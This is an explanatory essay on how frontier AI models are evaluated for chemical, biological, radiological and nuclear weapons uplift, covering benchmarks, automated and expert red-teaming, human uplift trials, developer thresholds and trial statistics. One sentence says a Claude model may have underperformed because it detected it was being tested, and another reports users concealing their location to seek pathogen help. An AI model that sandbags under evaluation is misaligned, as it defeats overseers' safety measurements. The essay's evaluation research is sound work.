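# Combining automated red-teaming with human expert studies in CBRN capability evaluations of frontier AI models

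## What these evaluations measure and why they go out of date

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Most are currently large language models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They know a great deal of chemistry and biology, and developers and governments test whether that knowledge could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, roughly defines chemical weapons as those that poison the body, biological weapons as those that use living organisms or toxins derived from them, radiological weapons as those that harm through ionising radiation or contamination, and nuclear weapons as those that release the energy of fission or fusion. Biology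 has had by far the most public study. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compared the safety policies of twelve companies and found that developers also give radiological and nuclear risks less attention there.

By autumn 2026, some of the people closest to the issue considered it urgent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were stepping up biological testing and access controls, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times report from September. In the same report, Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety predicted a "Mythos moment" for biology, meaning a shock like the one Anthropic's Mythos model had caused in computer security. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* describes five cases Anthropic had just disclosed, in which users hid their countries while asking its Claude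 models for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Then the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, warned that AI could change the picture dramatically. Specialists disagreed about whom to fear. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, quoted in Enikos' *MI5*, a Greek summary of the Guardian's coverage, worries most about states and organisations that already have scientists and laboratories, because AI amplifies existing expertise. Others worried about novices and terrorist groups. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, told the Financial Times that scientists had reached no consensus on the level of risk. A good number of them think present safeguards suffice, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in its Japanese edition.

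### Capability and safeguards

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do without refusals and filters. A safeguard evaluation restores those protections and measures how far a determined user gets. The results can be very different for the same product. The Irish Times reported that Fable, Anthropic's leading model in September 2026, passed most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8. A capability evaluation of Fable tests Fable's own answers, but a member of the public who asks it about virology will mostly get answers from Opus 4.8.

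How much each result matters depends on how the developer releases the model. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. As Zhang points out, users can then switch off external filters and train away the refusals. The developer cannot recall the model, so the capability result is nearly all that matters. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can rely on safeguards, but it still needs the capability result to know how much those safeguards must block.

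### What uplift means

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the internet and other public tools alone. A capable model may still provide little uplift to someone who has a search engine and is willing to search patiently.

Take an invented example. A hundred novices try a harmless laboratory exercise with the internet, and 40 succeed. Another hundred try it with the internet and a model, and 60 succeed. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define the uplift ratio as the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it:

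U = 60% / 40% = 1.5

A ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it has no units, so researchers can compare effects on success rates, quality scores and speed. But the ratio doesn't show the starting point. A rise from 2% to 3% also gives 1.5, although only one more person in a hundred succeeds. If nobody succeeds without the model, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, though, zero successes in the comparison group may be bad luck, so the flag is more reliable when that group is larger.

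*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. The ratio can fall below 1, and in the public studies that Vaccaro and colleagues list, it ranges from 0.94 to 2.5. The lowest figure comes from an exercise by the research organisation RAND in which 15 teams planned attacks on paper, and it was not statistically distinguishable from no effect. The highest comes from Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4.

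Uplift also depends on who is doing the task and what the task is. A lone novice may gain information and help with troubleshooting and still fail in the laboratory. A state laboratory is already so capable that its uplift ratio may be small, yet a small gain there could matter more in absolute terms. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) therefore recommends reporting separate figures for each kind of user, and warns against directly comparing estimates from written tests with estimates from laboratories.

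### Four kinds of evidence

Evaluators have four main ways to find out whether a model is dangerous. The costs and durations below are order-of-magnitude estimates, since both vary considerably with the scope of the exercise.

| Kind of evidence | What it shows | What it cannot show | Rough cost and duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | How much the model knows, and whether it knows more than its predecessor | Whether a person could put the answers to use | Specialists' time to write the questions, then little; hours per model |
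| Automated red-teaming | Which of many machine-written attempts draw harmful help | Whether that help would get a person further than a web search | Computing, plus experts to check a sample; hours to days |
| Expert red-teaming | That a specialist can get dangerous help from the model | How often other users would get it, and how they would do without it | Scarce specialists' time; days to weeks |
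| Uplift trials | How much better a defined group does with the model on a defined task | Success at the real, dangerous task; the effect of later models | Dozens to hundreds of participants, plus graders; months |

Evaluators rely mainly on question sets. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on tasks such as reading figures and handling DNA sequences. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, written by virologists to test practical laboratory knowledge. Evaluators with access to the questions can rerun them on each new model and compare the scores. It is much less clear what the scores mean for a novice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts write the questions, in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, may not notice a wrong answer, and may not think of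 the follow-up question that would have exposed it.

Red-teaming gets closer to misuse because a person or program plays the adversary and keeps trying. A single success proves that the capability exists. But Vaccaro and colleagues complain that the exercise tends to stop as soon as the harmful text appears, so it doesn't show whether a person could have acted on the text or found the same thing with a search engine. Gupta and colleagues make the related point that a few striking transcripts do not establish that the model helps non-experts in general.

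Automated red-teaming has both weaknesses and a third, because a language model often grades the answers as well as writing the attempts, and it may get the science wrong. Its advantage is that software can repeat the same thousand attempts on every new model, whereas results from human experts depend on who takes part and what resources they have.

Only the uplift trial has a comparison group, and that group makes the trial slow. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 novices for 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of more than 22,000 paid hours, excluding staff time and materials. Studies done on paper don't take much less work. For the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues invited over 7,000 people, of whom 527 took part. Specialists then graded some 700 attack plans at least four times each, or about 2,800 gradings (the paper gives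 the number of specialists as 78 in one place and 67 in another). Gupta and colleagues say that relying on human graders constrains cost and scale.

Smaller trials are cheaper, but they often cannot settle the question. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a trial that was too small for statistically significant results. It argues that watching people work with a model is still valuable because it shows how the model helps them. That seems right for designing safeguards, but such observations seem less useful for deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

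Even a large trial uses proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that researchers think need the same skills as making a biological weapon. Steph Guerra of RAND told the Financial Times that no study can follow the whole path in biology, because that would mean letting a participant make a real weapon. The choice of proxies also leaves gaps, since most evaluations cover the design and production of a pathogen. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, told Transformer in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that the operational side of an attack is less well understood.

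All four kinds of evidence are better for showing that a model is dangerous than for showing that it is safe. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can do the first but not the second. Zhang quotes him and also cites Anthropic, which acknowledged the same month that, after extensive evaluation, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme. Anthropic also expected that it might soon be difficult or impossible to show that a model falls below the next threshold, the level of capability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards.

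### The pace of trials and the pace of models

Hong and colleagues ran their laboratory trial from 26 June to 22 August 2025. They found no significant difference between novices with and without language models in completing the main workflow. Their paper is dated 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In those 180 days, six models set a new record on the index: GPT-5 Pro on 7 October, Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February. That pace was not unusual. From February 2024 to June 2026, seventeen models held the top place, for a median of about seven weeks.

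Faster publication would help only a little, because the trial lasted eight weeks. That is longer than the median time a model remains the leader, and the leading model changed during the trial. Participants received GPT-5 on 7 August, the day of its release, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. Even results published the day after the last session would have covered a mix of models, some of them already surpassed.

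The six records show that newer models had overtaken the ones in the trial several times before its results appeared, but not that danger rose each time. Epoch AI ranks models by their central estimates and counts any increase as a record. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by about half a point, though their confidence intervals span about nine or ten points. Over the whole period the record rose from 150.0 to just under 155.9, and even the intervals for the first and last of those models overlap. The index also measures general ability, so a model can score higher by improving at mathematics and coding without getting better at guiding cell culture work. Developers run some human studies themselves, closer to release. Vaccaro and colleagues list one from Anthropic's November 2025 report on Claude Opus 4.5, with an uplift ratio of 1.97, but they give no sample size or design.

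Changes outside the models also make results go out of date. Hong and colleagues expect people to get better at getting help from models, and interfaces and laboratory tools to improve, so their results may understate the worst case. It is also becoming harder to assemble a comparison group that doesn't use language models. Hong and colleagues gave half of their novices internet access without language models, and had to block the AI summaries that search engines now place above search results.

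Reassuring results, which a developer would most like to rely on when releasing a model, go out of date faster than worrying ones. If a trial shows that a model gave novices substantial help, a stronger successor with the same training and tools probably gives at least as much, so the warning still applies. But if a trial shows no clear effect, the next model may have acquired the skill that was missing.

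### Frequent machine tests, occasional human trials

Vaccaro and colleagues also write that models advance from week to week while large human studies take months, and that rerunning a full trial for every version would bring evaluation to a halt. They propose using past trials to learn how changes in benchmark scores correlate with changes in uplift, then forecasting each new model's uplift from its scores. Researchers would keep human trials for spot checks and for cases in which the forecast exceeds a preset limit.

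Automated red-teaming can fill the same role as the benchmarks. The general proposal is to run automated tests often, run human trials at intervals, and use the human results to correct the automated ones. Suppose a human trial finds a ratio of 1.5 for one model, and the evaluators also run a fixed set of automated tests on it. When its successor arrives, they rerun those tests within days. A similar score is a reason to keep using the old estimate for a while, though it doesn't prove the estimate still holds. A large rise is a reason to strengthen safeguards provisionally and begin a new human trial, which then shows whether the automated score rose too much or too little.

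The scheme depends on machine scores and human uplift moving together from one generation of models to the next, and so far there is little data to check whether they do. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of people using language models on harmful tasks, one of them about computer security. Five of the nine report an uplift ratio.

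## Setting the threshold and the threat scenario

The same uplift ratio can be alarming or irrelevant, depending on who took part, what they attempted and what help they already had. Evaluators need to specify these conditions before the test, along with the result that would change a decision about the model. Otherwise a developer can decide what the results mean after seeing them.

### Choices to make before the test

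The threat actor in the scenario determines who takes part in the human study. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four tiers of actor: novices with a basic science education, semi-skilled people with roughly a master's degree, expert teams with doctorates and a laboratory, and state programmes. A trial with novices reveals little about how much a model would help an expert team, which needs no help with the basics. Some actors don't fit neatly into these tiers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* mentions experts from neighbouring fields, who can use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge, and insiders, who can get around identity checks and monitoring.

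Evaluators also choose a domain and the stages of an attack to cover, and results can differ greatly between stages. The same review cites an experiment in which novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than an internet-only group on computer-based biology tasks. Hong and colleagues, however, found no significant gain in completing laboratory work.

The threshold also depends on the baseline used for comparison. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, before the current chatbots existed. Hong and colleagues used today's internet without language models. A developer could also compare its new model with everything now public, including its rivals' models. That baseline isolates what one release adds, but it misses gains that build up over several releases. If five successive releases each raise attackers' success rate by 10% relative to the previous one,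 no single release looks alarming, but together they raise it by 61%.

California's SB-53, a law on frontier AI, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. Companies write their thresholds with much larger attacks in mind. A test built around those thresholds could therefore fail to detect that a model helps with attacks the law counts as catastrophic. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own proposal.

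Finally, evaluators decide what result would trigger action. Anthropic set this threshold in advance at a ratio of 2 for its trials with experts, but its overall policy is less specific. The April 2026 version named no test results that would count as crossing a threshold. It called instead for a compelling argument that the model does not significantly raise the chance of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe. This leaves room for judgement when tests conflict, but outsiders cannot know beforehand what would count against the model.

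### The thresholds in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a lower threshold for help with known weapons and an upper threshold for help with new ones. The table paraphrases these and Google DeepMind's single threshold. The Anthropic entries draw on the *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, and on the model summaries updated on 2 October (Anthropic, 2026). The other entries come from Anterola and colleagues' July comparison and concern older models.

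| Threshold | What the model would be able to do | Latest designation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage | Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 (September 2026), Haiku 5.5 (October 2026): treated as crossed |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the rare, world-leading specialist whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon | The same three models: not crossed |
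| OpenAI, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | GPT-5.5 (April 2026): treated as reached |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the engineering or synthesis without people | GPT-5.5: OpenAI presented its tests as ruling this out |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025): not reached |

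Amazon's 2025 safety framework also has a single threshold, for models that would enable a non-specialist to make and deploy a CBRN weapon. Anterola and colleagues think the lower thresholds are similar enough for companies to agree on a common one. They think agreement is less likely at the upper level, where Google DeepMind has no equivalent threshold.

A threshold's wording can decide whether a model crosses it. Until May 2026, CB-2 covered models that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic wrote in its April system card for Opus 4.7 that many models already met this description if it was read literally, but that this reading did not match the risk the company had in mind. On 26 May, Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold to track that risk more closely, and it now requires the model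 to substitute for scarce experts.

In the June system card *Claude Fable 5*, the company judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but wrote that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. That comes close to the threshold's old wording. There was a good case for revising it, because "significant help" could describe a competent literature search. But when a developer rewrites a threshold that its models have arguably already met, outsiders have less reason to trust its next designation.

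### From idea to use

These thresholds concern weapons that someone actually makes or uses, while most tests cover only a step or two on the way. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, formulating it, delivering it and evading detection. Lack of information is mainly an obstacle to planning. Physical barriers matter more for acquisition and delivery. Enhancement and formulation depend on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing and seldom write down. If each p is the chance of completing a stage after completing all the earlier ones, the chance of completing the whole chain is

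P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 50% chance of forming a workable plan and then a 0.2% chance of completing every later stage. The overall chance is 0.1%. A model that makes planning certain to succeed raises it to 0.2%, which is an uplift ratio of 2, although the absolute chance is still tiny. Later models can then increase the overall chance only by helping with the other five stages.

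Published test results roughly fit this picture. Models now score so high on planning questions that the tests are saturated. Scores on tests of enhancement are high and still rising. Experts average about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and GPT-5.5 scored about 52% in April 2026. Anthropic has since reported 59% for Mythos 5 and 58% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos Preview outperformed three quarters of human participants on a task that involved designing biological sequences.

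Evidence on the full chain is much weaker. Anthropic's trials with experts gave ratios of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just under the preset limit of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, and it made more critical errors. As Anterola and colleagues point out, the samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have underperformed because it detected that it was being tested. Vaccaro and colleagues list a ratio of 2.5 for Opus 4, apparently from a different exercise, so whether that model exceeded 2 depends on the task.

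The physical barriers are less reassuring than the formula suggests, because someone who fails to acquire materials or deliver a weapon one way may try another. If three independent routes each work 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The real figure would probably be lower, because a person who lacks the skill for one route is likely to struggle with the others. Better biological design tools and laboratory automation are also weakening the barriers. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* argues that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Part of its evidence is the guidance that models gave for recovering a live virus. Anterola and colleagues consider this evidence a serious challenge to the idea that the need for tacit knowledge protects us, but note that it doesn't demonstrate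 the whole chain of steps.

They would eventually like a common limit based on uplift at acquisition, formulation and delivery. Experts would estimate the uplift at each stage as a range, and a computer would draw many random values from those ranges and combine them. A model would cross the limit if at least a tenth of the combined results exceeded a ratio of, say, 2. Nobody has yet produced the estimates, and none of the tests that Anterola and colleagues considered is specific to delivery. There is also no record of sophisticated modern attacks to check the experts' numbers against.

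Anterola and colleagues propose disregarding gains in planning and enhancement, arguing that these gains don't change the overall chance. Under their formula, that is true only once people with a model almost always complete those stages. High scores on planning questions aren't evidence of this, since a novice may not know what to ask. For enhancement, they describe the tests as unsaturated. I would keep both stages in the calculation and estimate how little they add.

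### Ruling a capability in or out

A single dangerous answer doesn't prove that a model crosses CB-1, because the threshold covers significant help all the way to deployment, and no ethical test can extend that far. Ruling CB-1 out is also hard, because evaluators would have to show that no plausible user could get such help, whatever prompts or tools they tried. Even 50 failed attempts in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of nearly 6%, and they cover only the kinds of attempt that someone thought to make.

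Anthropic's evidence therefore gives reason to suspect that Mythos 5.1 crosses the CB-1 threshold, but does not settle the question. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable, and it scored far above the experts' average on the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities "may" cross the threshold.

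Anthropic does reach a verdict on CB-2, and bases it on what the model did badly. In red-teaming, Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, offered overoptimistic plans, sometimes misreported the literature and ignored practical limits such as laboratory space. Biology experts gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, and no expert has yet rated any Claude model the equal of a world-leading specialist. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, found that most of the determination depends on such failures in human red-teaming. These failures are relevant because CB-2 is about replacing rare judgement. But Anthropic suspects they were more pronounced in the earlier version its experts tested, which was trained not to refuse, and says this modestly lowers its confidence.

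One exercise in the same system card provides contrary evidence. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with a doctorate and an expert in using language models, planned a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and a generalist team received the highest score for innovation. The model seems to have made up for missing expertise, but an exercise with only five teams, all working on paper, is weak evidence about whether a model could replace the world's best experts.

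Anthropic rules out CB-2 for smaller models by comparing them with stronger ones. It gave Haiku 5.5 only automated tests and reasoned that Haiku did not cross the threshold because stronger models had not. This saves a lot of expert time and is probably right in most cases. But Anthropic found that Haiku did better than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on part of one test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences, which shows that a model can be weaker overall and still be stronger at a skill that matters.

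### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

In 2025, developers began to treat this uncertainty as a reason for precaution. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company could not rule out dangerous uplift, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. That August, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its High capability threshold, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had done so. Unneeded safeguards mostly inconvenience users, including legitimate biologists, which is less serious than the catastrophe that missing safeguards could contribute to. Developers that publish their models' weights cannot take this precaution as easily.

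Once a company has assumed that its models cross the lower threshold, another high score on a CB-1 test changes little. Anthropic writes that it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place. Later tests have to establish whether those safeguards work everywhere people use the model. No capability evaluation would have found the gap that The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes, in which Anthropic's biological filters did not run on its contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026.

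The upper threshold still requires capability tests, but there too Anthropic has begun to add safeguards before it concludes that a model has crossed the threshold. It judges that Opus 5.5 does not cross CB-2, but restricts the model's help with dual-use biology research. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have the same designation but narrower safeguards. If Anthropic later wanted to loosen the restrictions, it would need evidence that the model lacks the capability, which is much harder to obtain than the grounds for doubt that led to them.

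### Why each domain needs its own scenario

Results from biology do not carry over to the other three domains, because attackers face different obstacles there. Much of the relevant biology is public, and practical laboratory skill is a large part of the barrier, so a harmless laboratory exercise is a reasonable proxy task. Much of the relevant chemistry is public too, but chemicals do not reproduce, so making enough material, obtaining controlled ingredients and handling chemicals safely matter more. A written chemistry test could fail to measure any of these abilities.

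Little of the basic knowledge behind radiological weapons is secret, and the main obstacle is access to strong radioactive material, which regulators license and track. A model may add little to what a search engine provides, so a useful scenario would concentrate on planning and access. For nuclear weapons, by contrast, governments classify much of the design knowledge, states guard the fissile material, and producing it takes an industrial effort. A state programme with gaps in its expertise is a more realistic actor than a novice, and only graders with security clearance could judge whether the model had filled one of those gaps.

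Public testing is very uneven across the four CBRN domains. All the automated weapons-related tests in Anthropic's September system card are biological. For chemistry, the card relies on expert red-teaming, and the experts disagreed sharply. Two considered Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a score of 0. The card describes no radiological or nuclear test. CB-1, CB-2, and OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds for biology and chemistry don't cover radiological or nuclear risks either. Google DeepMind and Amazon use the wider CBRN label, but readers can't always tell from it which domains a company has tested.

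Governments may test AI models' nuclear capabilities in secret, since a published set of questions could reveal the knowledge it was meant to protect. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a domain has been tested secretly or not at all.

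## Running controlled human trials

An uplift trial works like the trial of a new drug. Researchers recruit people who resemble the threat actor in the scenario, decide at random who may use the model, set everyone the same task and compare the results. Random assignment makes the comparison fair by tending to spread talent, motivation and prior knowledge evenly across the groups. Any difference in results then comes from the model or from luck, and luck matters less as the trial gets larger.

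The early trials on biological weapons were paper exercises. Gupta and colleagues summarise two from 2024. In RAND's exercise with 15 teams, the difference between plans made with and without a language model was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64, meaning that a useless model would produce a difference at least this large 64% of the time). OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students, comparing GPT-4 plus the web with the web alone. GPT-4 gave at most a mild benefit, which was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Both studies tested models that are now about three years old.

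### Designing the comparison

Trials recruit very different people as "novices." Hong and colleagues recruited adults around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory techniques, but half of them came from biological fields. Gupta and colleagues set a minimum as well as a maximum. In three of the four CBRN domains, participants needed at least one college course in a relevant subject but could not have a degree in it. The minimum was there because someone with no science background could hardly act on technical guidance. The nuclear domain had no minimum, because introductory courses teach little about weapons.

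Volunteers also differ from attackers in persistence. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the researchers counted them as not completing the work, as is standard in medicine. Excluding them would hide part of the model's effect if it made people less likely to give up.

An independent statistician assigned participants to groups in Hong and colleagues' study, using a public source of random numbers at times fixed beforehand so that nobody could redraw the groups to get a split they preferred. Gupta and colleagues call their study a randomised trial and tried to balance the groups by prior experience with language models, but they don't describe how they assigned participants.

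Participants also need some practice with the model, or the trial partly measures their unfamiliarity with it. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in prompting and spotting false answers before assigning them to groups, so that the two groups would differ only in access to the models.

Hong and colleagues blocked language models on participants' devices and on the network to keep the internet baseline free of them. They also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read discussion forums but not post, since an expert on a forum could have given the same kind of help as a model. Four of the 76 people in the internet group still admitted to occasionally using AI for study. Such use makes uplift look smaller than it is, though excluding the four changed none of the conclusions.

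In a capability evaluation, the group with model access should use a model without safeguards, because otherwise a refusal looks the same as a lack of knowledge. Hong and colleagues used models with the safety classifiers switched off.

Graders should not know which participants had access to the model. In the laboratory trial, couriers delivered samples under coded identities and in mixed batches to staff who did not know which group each sample came from. Written plans are harder to disguise. Facilitators in the Amazon study removed remarks such as "the LLM told me" before the experts saw the plans, but a grader may still recognise a language model's prose. Participants always know which group they are in, and this can affect their effort.

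Some trials add a condition in which the model does the task alone. If it outscores the people it is helping, they are not using all of its ability, and uplift could rise as users get better at working with it, even if the model doesn't change. This condition is practical for written and computer tasks, but for laboratory work the model would need a robot.

Researchers should write down the main outcome and the statistical test before they see the results. Hong and colleagues registered both publicly but later made two changes. After the study ended, they lowered the standard for one laboratory task because participants had received too little material to meet the original one fairly. They also replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. They made both changes before learning which group each participant had been in, so they could not have chosen them to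 favour a particular result.

### A laboratory trial with few successes

Hong and colleagues set five tasks that model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials throughout. Participants received objectives without instructions and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

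Only nine of the 153 participants managed all three. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The models seem to have helped with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly all sessions, the gap was larger, 79.7% to 62.5%, and statistically significant. This comparison is weaker evidence, because access to a model may have influenced who kept attending. The model group also finished cell culture about six days sooner. Across four tasks, it was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

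Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which combines weak evidence from several tasks and gives a range of plausible values for the effect. They estimated that an AI model multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the multiplier is above 1. For the core sequence alone, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). A modest benefit is the most plausible reading, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, and both intervals include no effect and a doubling.

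The participants' conversations with the models suggest why so few finished. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for DNA assembly they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

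People who relied heavily on the models did no better at cell culture than those who used them little. In the model group, 40% never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. Four hours of training may have been too little to teach people to use the models well.

### What a null result leaves open

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will find a significant difference if a real one of a given size exists. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power. Based on pilot simulations, they expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core sequence, which would have required about 75 people per group. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted lower rates, 12% and 27%, but these were also too high.

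How large would the effect have had to be for the trial to detect it reliably? The gap between the groups has to stand out from chance variation, which the standard error measures:

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. For 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the gap must be about 2.49 standard errors. Of these, 1.645 make the result significant, and another 0.842 raise the chance of getting such a result to 80%. Suppose that 20% of the model group had succeeded:

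SE = √(0.066 × 0.934/76 + 0.20 × 0.80/77) ≈ 0.054

2.49 × 0.054 ≈ 0.134

The required gap is 13.4 percentage points, from 6.6% to 20%. This simple formula slightly understates the gap when successes are rare. The exact test that Hong and colleagues used requires a success rate of about 22%, as does a two-sided version of the simple test. For the customary 80% chance of detection, the models would therefore have had to more than triple the novices' success rate, from 5 people in 76 to about 17 in 77.

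Hong and colleagues' own later calculation is slightly more favourable. It gives the trial 73% power to detect a rise in success to about 17%, but only 36% power to detect a rise to about 12%. By either calculation, the trial would probably have missed a true doubling. Detecting a doubling with 80% power would take at least 250 people per group, more than three times as many as took part, and about 74,000 hours of participants' time.

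"No significant difference" is therefore not evidence of safety. It means that the results are compatible with no effect, but these results are equally compatible with a ratio of 2. Reporting results this way also gives developers who want a reassuring headline an incentive to recruit few people, because smaller and sloppier trials are less likely to find a significant difference.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Researchers choose in advance the smallest uplift that would matter, called the margin, and assume that the true uplift is at least that large. They can reject this assumption only if the whole confidence interval falls below the margin. A full equivalence test has a margin on each side, but only the upper one matters for safety, and statisticians call this one-sided version a non-inferiority test. A small trial has a wide interval and usually fails the test, which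 gives the developer a reason to recruit more people.

Hong and colleagues designed their trial to find a difference and set no margin. With a margin of 2 for the uplift ratio, the trial would fail, because the interval reaches 2.62. With a margin of ten percentage points for the difference, it would pass, because the upper end of that interval is only about six or seven points. The same nine successes would thus support opposite conclusions. Researchers have to base the margin on the threat scenario and choose it before they see the results.

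Equivalence trials need many people when the task is very hard. Suppose the model makes no difference and 6.6% succeed in each group. Ruling out a doubling of the success rate with 80% power would then take about 360 people per group, and ruling out a 1.5-fold increase would take more than 1,000. If 55% succeed in each group, as in cell culture, about 60 people per group are enough to rule out a 1.5-fold increase. So it makes sense to choose proxy tasks that around half of the comparison group can complete, though such tasks may leave out the steps that would stop most real attackers.

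### Written tasks and the model on its own

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as an internet-only group (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, some for as long as 13 hours. The models were from the same period as those in Hong and colleagues' trial.

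The study combined two small experiments. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Comparing each person's results under the two conditions removes the effect of differences in talent. Another 47 people, with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, worked on long computer tasks. Most did a single task, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without models.

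The overall ratio needs careful interpretation. Zhang and colleagues describe a roughly fourfold gain on one test of pathogen knowledge as the most extreme case, yet the overall ratio is slightly higher, so it evidently comes from a statistical model and not from averaging the gains on each test. Ten people also produced most of the written answers, and they may not represent novices in general. Still, even the lower end of the interval is well above 1, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the effect.

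The internet group was less closely controlled than the one in the laboratory trial. Zhang and colleagues told participants not to use language models and logged activity on their own platform, but they could have missed use elsewhere. Most of the people answering written questions were hourly staff working on site, with little reason to cheat. A few participants found questions from two public tests online, and the researchers stopped collecting data early for one of the tests. In one long virology task, everyone received the scientific paper behind the problem. This probably reduced the measured benefit, because a model could have helped participants find the paper.

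On four tests, Zhang and colleagues could also compare the novices with experts who had only the internet, and the novices with models did better on three. The comparison may have favoured the novices, who reportedly had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. It still shows that a novice with a model can produce expert-level answers, but not that the novice understands them or could act on them.

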